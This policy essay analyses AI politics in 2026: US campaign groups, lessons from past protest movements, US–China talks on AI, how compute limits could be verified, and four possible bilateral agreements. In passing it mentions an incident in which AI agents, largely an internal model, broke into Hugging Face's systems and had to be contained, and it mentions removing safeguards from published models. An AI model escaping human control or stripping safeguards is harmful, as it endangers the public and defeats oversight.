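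An industry-backed campaign group lost ground in 2026 to groups that favour AI safety. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that may spend unlimited sums on elections), started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others to discourage regulation. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that it received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. It then lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it had entered. Groups that favour AI safety did well, though many of their candidates might have won anyway in such a strong year for Democrats.

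WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Hashim predicts that a law requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models will pass in the first months of 2027. Such a law could restrain frontier development directly. He made the prediction the morning after the election, when the Democrats seemed likely to have 56 senators. They would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, and 11 to override a presidential veto. Trump has opposed a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage, so a bill he would sign is likely to be weaker than the one Hashim describes.

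### What earlier protests suggest

Research on whether protest can restrain a technology is at an early stage. In 2023 a researcher who had taken part in AI protests estimated how much several campaigns against other technologies had raised the chance of the result they wanted. The estimates were highest for decisions that one institution or country could take. They were 30 to 60 percentage points for the cancellation of a Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, and 30 to 50 for Europe's halt to new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s. They were much lower for international agreements. The researcher estimated that the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s raised the chance of the arms treaties that followed it by 5 to 15 points, and that campaigners against ozone-depleting chemicals raised the chance of the later global rules by 1 to 10.

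These numbers are informed guesses. The researcher spent only two to five hours on each case and asked experts to point out what he had missed. A reader soon found a flaw in the method, which subtracted the chance of success without protest from 100 per cent. If a government had a 60 per cent chance of banning something anyway, the method credited protesters with 40 percentage points, as if they had made the ban certain. If they had raised the chance only to 70 per cent, their contribution was 10 points. The researcher agreed and redefined the estimates as the difference between the chances of success with and without protest, but nobody can observe either chance.

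Another problem is that the comparison mostly covers technologies that were restrained, so it cannot show how often protests fail. Another critic objected that none of the campaigns had faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that governments considered so important for competition. Sweden's decision to give up its nuclear weapons programme partly answers the point about competition, though Sweden was not racing a rival superpower.

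The same researcher studied genetically modified crops in more depth, with 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to the crops rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. Events with no logical connection to the crops, such as mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, helped to cause the shift. The protests were often tiny, but activists succeeded because they had organised beforehand and Green politicians in several governments agreed with them. Individual countries then imposed bans, and companies came to prefer common European rules to a patchwork of national ones.

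He concluded in 2023 that protesters were unlikely to win a pause in AI development soon, mainly because they had no comparable allies in politics. Their political support has since changed more than the size of the protests. American states are also producing a patchwork of AI laws, and a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set national minimum rules. But restricting frontier development gives a state little protection if the same work continues elsewhere, whereas a European government could keep genetically modified maize out of its own fields whatever others planted.

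### Broad but shallow?

Industry-backed groups argue that people do not dislike AI enough to change their votes. They can point to the tiny share who rank it as their top issue, and to Pew's surveys, where concern has barely changed since 2023 even though the technology has advanced enormously. Agreeing with a pollster that AI is moving too fast takes no effort, and many of the people who agree use AI every day.

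Campaign professionals acted as if the issue mattered. Hashim and colleagues found that the Democrats' congressional campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its suggested messages for almost half of the key races. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising, ahead of crime. Brad Carson, who leads a network of groups supporting AI safety, argues that politics depends on "stitching together intense voters", even if there are few of them. Gun control and abortion have rarely been top issues for most Americans either, but both have swung elections. Carson has an interest in promoting this view, but the history of SANE and Women Strike for Peace supports it.

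The advertisements also show what the campaigns thought would work. In one Montana advertisement, the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of extinction, but the Democratic committee focused on Republicans who had backed tax breaks for data centres. The ballot measures are the best evidence that concern can make people act, and they too were mostly about local costs. Concern about AI therefore seems shallow where the danger is distant but fairly deep where people expect to be harmed directly, as was also true of concern about nuclear tests.

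Political support could become more partisan as it grows. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. Adlai Stevenson's 1956 proposal divided the parties over nuclear tests for about a year, and Kennedy later needed senators from both to approve the test ban treaty. Labow reports that similar shares of both parties still want the government to keep AI under human control. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue yet, since 39 per cent of adults trust neither to handle it well.

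Today's critics of AI have wealthier supporters, more allies in legislatures and better access to the companies' staff than the campaigners of 1957 had. But they lack a demand as simple as "stop the tests", and no single measure would satisfy everyone in the 64 per cent.

AI has caused no foreign outcry against the United States comparable to the one that helped to move Eisenhower and Dulles. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 34 of 37 countries surveyed by Gallup, more adults had positive than negative feelings about the technology. An American president who refuses to slow AI development may face angry voters, but he has little reason to fear the "moral isolation" that troubled Dulles.

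## Whether public pressure could lead to a US–China agreement

An agreement on frontier AI would have to bind both the United States and China, and American voters can pressure only their own government. By December 2026 the two governments had resumed official talks on AI, but their leaders had put little in writing.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for two years. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to resume them. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, confirmed this. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep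 AI models away from non-state actors. Xinhua's report of Guo's remarks does not mention a protocol.

The firmest commitments date from Xi's state visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes almost identical statements from the White House and the Chinese State Council. Both set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for what the State Council calls AI.

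These promises to talk leave the details open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. On 12 November the governments were still developing the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). They also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models.

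A week later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails". The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports no agreement on AI. In it, only Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

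The next day, Bessent made a larger claim, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He then spoke of "major" military operations, which would be a much narrower promise. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and Udinmwen notes that neither side has explained how it would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

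| Date | American account | Chinese account | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Dialogue, and a protocol on non-state actors | Dialogue | Spoken |
| 25–26 September | Dialogue and incident channel | Dialogue and incident channel | Written by both |
| 19 November | Some joint guardrails are needed | Xi says the two should coordinate on safety | Trump's remark and a Chinese summary |
| 20 November | Humans must take part in military decisions | Not in Xinhua's account | Bessent's remark |

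Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. A new American chip rule took effect the same day. Chinese companies had been getting around export controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data centres.

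The United States is thus offering talks on shared risks while using chip controls to slow China's AI development. Kennedy likewise kept building missiles while he negotiated the test ban, but he wasn't restricting the Soviet Union's supply of uranium. The chip controls give Beijing a reason to treat any American proposal for limits as another attempt to hold China back.

### How pressure could reach Beijing

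Chinese citizens cannot vote the leadership out or legally organise a national movement against its policy. They also seem to like AI more than Americans do. In an Ipsos survey cited in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents saw AI products as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos's online sample in China is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, and some respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that the government promotes. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap of 44 percentage points.

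People can like AI products and still want rules for them. In April 2023 the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing surveyed 566 people in China about an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. About 27 per cent supported the pause, while more than 90 per cent supported an ethics, safety and governance framework for large models used in products. The sample was not random and the survey is old, but it suggests that public demand for safety in China would more readily lead to supervision of products than to a halt.

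The Chinese government sometimes responds to public anger about a visible harm. In 2008, the US Embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings of fine-particle pollution, which the city's own reports left out. Chinese internet users and newspapers asked the government for the same figures, and it started to publish them. After severe smog in January 2013, the government adopted a national plan, and within four years Beijing's average fine-particle level had fallen by about a third. This resembles the start of the fallout protests, which also drew on measurements that officials did not control. But China could act alone on smog, because closing coal boilers in Beijing gave the United States no advantage and did not require checking that the United States was closing its own.

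Chatbots could follow the same path. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. The rules would require a person to take over the conversation when a user threatened suicide. As in the United States, harm to families led officials to regulate the product, and the rules do not limit how capable the underlying model may be.

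Scientists are a more promising route. In March 2024 Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing under the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private conferences, and agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. The Chinese participants included Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes a wider network of such meetings at universities and think tanks. These meetings resemble the Pugwash conferences of the Cold War.

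Xiao Qian, a deputy director at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, describes the Chinese debate in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). She reports that the heads of two leading Chinese developers, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai, have spoken publicly about artificial general intelligence and the need to evaluate its safety. But Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet. She asks both governments to protect scientists who fear that joining such meetings could make later travel harder.

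These scientists can cite official policy in support. Xi devoted one of the four main parts of his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 to safety, and said people should "ensure that AI is always under human control". He used nearly the same words in Shenzhen. The party guards its control over information and security, so it has reasons to fear a system that nobody controls, whatever the public thinks. But Xi's words don't commit China to anything specific, and Xiao Qian concedes that Beijing has "yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda" for the dialogue. She thinks this has left the United States to set many of the topics.

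The Chinese government is clearer about what it opposes. After Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies, China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism". According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators expect more American controls and argue that these will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

World opinion could also influence Beijing, as it influenced Khrushchev when he was competing with China for support in Asia and Africa. China now competes for support in the same regions by offering AI as a public good. At the Shanghai conference, Xi promised to let 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and governments signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization based in China. If those countries came to see AI as a danger, Beijing would have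 to respond. At present, most of them want more access to the technology, which is nearly the opposite of what Nehru demanded in 1954.

### When only one country suffers the harm

American and Soviet fallout mixed in the stratosphere, so neither country could protect its children by ending only its own tests, and each had a direct interest in limiting the other's. Most AI harms so far have not created this kind of mutual interest. When an American chatbot harms American teenagers, Americans have a reason to restrain American companies, but the harm doesn't give Beijing a reason to restrain Chinese ones.

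Such a harm could even help China if public anger forced American laboratories to slow down, because Chinese developers could then catch up without their government conceding anything. Trump uses this argument against a slowdown. Asia Times reports that some Chinese commentators applied similar logic to American diplomacy, attributing Washington's request for talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Chinese officials who believe this may decide to wait, since they would have little reason to make concessions in exchange for restraint that American voters might impose anyway.

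Harm that crosses the border can be worse for cooperation because one country can blame the other. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks is for American laboratories to keep their lead. China's national vulnerability database announced what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the technology company Alibaba then banned the model internally. Each government can turn fear of the other's AI into support for its own. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, a commentary for the British think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) takes Anthropic's own warning about AI seriously but does not want it to become a cover for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry.

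This argument against one-sided pressure is strong but incomplete, because a government facing domestic demands to slow down has a good reason to ask its rival to slow down too. If opinion on AI resembles American opinion on nuclear tests, a frightened public would favour an agreement over a pause by the United States alone. Pollsters would have to ask about both options to test this.

The type of harm also matters. A system that escapes human control threatens people in both countries, whichever company built it. The two countries' interests briefly coincided during the Hugging Face break-in, when, Xiao Qian notes, an open model from Z.ai, a Chinese company, helped contain the American agents. She adds that if an AI system malfunctions and attacks a network in the other country, officials there may have little time to tell an accident from deliberate aggression, and they may retaliate. This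 risk gives both governments a reason to want an incident channel, even if neither cares about the other's citizens.

### What each side could see from outside

The 1963 treaty needed no inspectors because other countries could detect the debris and sound of an atmospheric explosion from far away. AI development produces much less evidence that other countries can detect, but an analyst can use satellite images to find a large data centre, count its cooling units and estimate its electricity use. Grid connections, transformer orders and company accounts provide further clues. Governments can also track the supply of chips, because very few companies design the most advanced ones or build the machines that make them.

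A calculation shows how far this would go. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that analysts still use as a standard unit, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second when it trains a model. With its share of cooling and other equipment, it uses about 1.4 kilowatts, slightly more than an average American home. The number of chips needed to finish a training run in a given time is:

total operations ÷ (4 × 10^14 × seconds of training)

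| Total operations | Chips | Time needed | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | 100,000 | 145 days | 140 megawatts |
| 10^24 | 1,000 | 29 days | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10^24 | 16 | 5 years | 22 kilowatts |

The first row roughly matches what the research group Epoch AI estimated for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. A site of that size is hard to hide. The chips in the second row would fit inside an ordinary office building, and newer chips would need even less space. Large training runs, like large underground explosions, are easier to detect than small ones. A high limit on training would therefore be easier to monitor than a low one, but it would also permit more capable systems.

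A satellite image also does not show what the chips are doing. The same building can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next, or work for a foreign client who rents it over the internet. A government could not tell from an exact count of its rival's chips whether a model had dangerous abilities or who was using it. Monitoring also gets harder as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate it would fall 64-fold in four years, and a training run that once needed 100,000 chips would need fewer than 1,600.

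Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification was an early and fairly optimistic look at how an AI agreement could be verified. He examined how inspectors had checked compliance with three types of nuclear agreement and applied the lessons to AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips. He concluded that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties would be no greater than those that nuclear arms control had managed. Engineers would have to develop secure ways to check how a chip had been used without exposing a company's secrets, and governments would have to set up a first, incomplete inspection system that they could quickly extend. His conclusion depends on governments letting inspectors into their data centres.

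The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence shows how much access a strict ban would require. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of clusters more powerful than 16 H100 chips. A cluster of that size would need about five years to reach the training limit (last row of the table), which helps explain the threshold. The draft would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Counting chips would not reveal a breach of that rule, because a new training method can be an idea known only to a few people. The drafters admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

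Rival companies are reluctant to grant each other access even within one country. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to test each other's models. The arrangement would have covered only released models, whereas a Chinese inspector would ask to see unreleased ones.

The new American chip rule may help verification by forcing data centre owners to find out who their Chinese customers are, which would give Washington a better picture of Chinese development. But the chip controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which foreign governments would find harder to count. Bessent says that China has ordered few of the H200 chips it can still buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own supply. Washington can track most of today's advanced chips partly because American companies design them, and it may lose that ability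 during the years when an agreement would depend on it.

### Four limited agreements

The partial test ban succeeded because it banned the tests each side could detect and allowed those the weapons laboratories most wanted to keep. Four possible AI agreements can be compared on the same two points.

| Agreement | Could the other side see a breach? | Are the costs similar? | What would continue? |
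|---|---|---|---|
| Notifying each other of incidents | Only if the effects spread | Low for both | All development and use |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | No | Low for both | All other military AI |
| Cap on large training runs | Very large ones, partly | No | Smaller runs and better methods |
| Ban on releasing certain models | Mostly yes | No | Development and internal use |

**Incident notification** is the closest to agreement, because the September texts already provide for a channel. It requires few concessions, although reporting an accident reveals something about a country's systems and embarrasses its companies. A breach would usually stay hidden, since a government that conceals its accidents looks the same from outside as one that has had none. A government also cannot pass on what a company has not told it, and in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI provided the explanation.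 Xiao Qian calls this an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that companies and universities have the knowledge while the state has the power to act. She proposes starting with named contact points in the relevant agencies. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the two sides should get used to talking before they need the channel.

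The US–China commitment to **human control of nuclear weapons** is better documented than Bessent's recent claim. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. Nobody outside a command centre could see whether software had taken over part of that decision. The promise may still hold, because neither leader would want a machine to start a nuclear war on his behalf. A government would be most tempted to break it if it feared that a surprise attack might destroy its leadership before it could respond. Xiao Junyong's *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the official magazine Beijing Review, lists nuclear decision-making among the high-risk areas that AI is entering, so the subject can be discussed in China. An agreement on it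 would not restrict commercial competition in AI.

**A cap on large training runs** is the only one of the four that would directly slow frontier development, and each side could argue that it favours the other. American companies have more computing power, so a cap would restrict them first and let Chinese developers catch up to the limit. Chinese officials could see the same cap as a way to stop China just before it has enough chips of its own to compete. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, which suggests a cap would restrict the United States more at first and China more later. If the limit stayed fixed while methods improved, developers on both sides would keep making better models under it.

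The terms for withdrawing would matter more than they did in 1963. Staying ready to resume atmospheric tests was expensive, but a country that left an agreement capping AI training could resume without such preparation, because its data centres would already be running on permitted work. Three months' notice, as in the test ban, would therefore give its rival little protection. The parties would also have to state the agreement's purpose. If it was to gain time for safety research, they would need to decide in advance what result would let them lift the cap. A government that expected to win the race afterwards could use the time under the cap to stockpile chips.

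**A ban on releasing certain models** would be the easiest to observe. A company that sells a model or puts it online for anyone to download has to announce it, and foreign experts can test it within hours. Secret transfers to an army or a group of hackers would be much harder to find. Governments have some practice with such controls. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export rules to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Bessent's protocol on non-state actors has a similar aim, and both governments have good reason to stop terrorists from getting a model that can help make a biological weapon.

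A ban could hurt one country's developers more than the other's, though, depending on what it covered. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run and adapt the models. This has won them users around the world. A ban on publishing weights would take away that advantage while American companies kept selling access to models on their own servers. A ban on all access, paid or free, would reduce the American companies' revenue. It would also hurt Chinese developers if they train their models partly on the answers of American ones, as some Americans suspect.

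Judging by 1963, the ban on releasing models has the best chance of becoming more than a declaration. Each side could check most of the other's compliance on its own, and both could continue the work they value most. If criminals or terrorists had used a released model, the ban would also respond to a harm that the public can understand.

### Internal models and underground tests

Moving nuclear tests underground ended most of the contamination, but the weapons programmes continued. A ban on releasing AI models could have a similar effect, with the most powerful models kept inside the companies. The companies may be moving that way on their own. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. It also reported that many employees no longer believe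 these models can be released safely, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

Under such an arrangement, people would no longer encounter the newest systems in daily life, and reporters and outside researchers could not test them. Complaints about chatbots would concern older models, which companies could make safer. A movement against frontier AI could lose its best examples, as the fallout protesters did after 1963, while capabilities kept rising. The AI laboratories would also have a strong interest in keeping the arrangement, as the weapons laboratories did.

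In other respects, the comparison makes internal models look safer than they are. An underground test destroyed the bomb, and rock contained nearly all the debris. An AI system keeps running, and people connect it to other computers so that it can work. The Hugging Face break-in came mostly from an internal model, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Public release mainly adds the risk of misuse by outsiders, so a ban on release would address that risk but leave the risk of losing control largely unchanged.

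Internal use also contributes more to the race than a test did. Designers learned from an explosion whether a weapon worked, but they still had to design the next one themselves. A capable model can write code and run experiments for its successor. A laboratory that stopped selling its best model and used all its chips for research might even advance faster, but it would need another source of money. Governments paid for underground tests from military budgets, whereas an AI company has investors who expect sales, so an internal-only policy would be hard to sustain unless the state became the main customer.

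Finally, seismographs on other continents recorded the larger underground tests, but an internal model produces no comparable signal. Rival governments could not tell from a data centre's electricity use whether it was running a highly dangerous model or an old chatbot, so they could easily overestimate what the other had. If releases were banned, the United States and China might each assume the worst about the other's hidden models and speed up work on their own.

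### States and developers outside a deal

The 1963 treaty could achieve most of its environmental benefit without France and China, because they tested comparatively little in the atmosphere. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would be in a similar position, since the strongest developers are all American or Chinese. The two governments would also have more power over other countries than Kennedy and Khrushchev had. Making advanced chips domestically is harder than mining uranium, and most of the world's chip supply depends on a few companies in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. The 2025 draft agreement builds its coalition around the United States and China partly because they could enforce limits on others.

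Other countries may not accept such limits. India asked the nuclear powers to stop tests that endangered Indians and gained nothing for India. Under a training cap, India would be asked to give up a technology it hopes to use, while the United States and China kept the models they already had. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946 on much the same grounds. China would find a cap especially awkward to defend because it has just invited dozens of developing countries to share in AI through its new organisation. These countries would have the same objection to a ban on releases, since Chinese open models are the most capable that many of them can run themselves.

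Small developers are a different problem. A group without a large data centre cannot train a frontier model from scratch, but it can adapt a published one at a tiny fraction of the original cost, for instance by removing the safeguards. It could do this in any country with few chips. Radioactive contamination in milk subsided within a few years of the last large tests, but copies of a published model do not decay, so a ban on releases would protect people only from models not yet published when it took effect.
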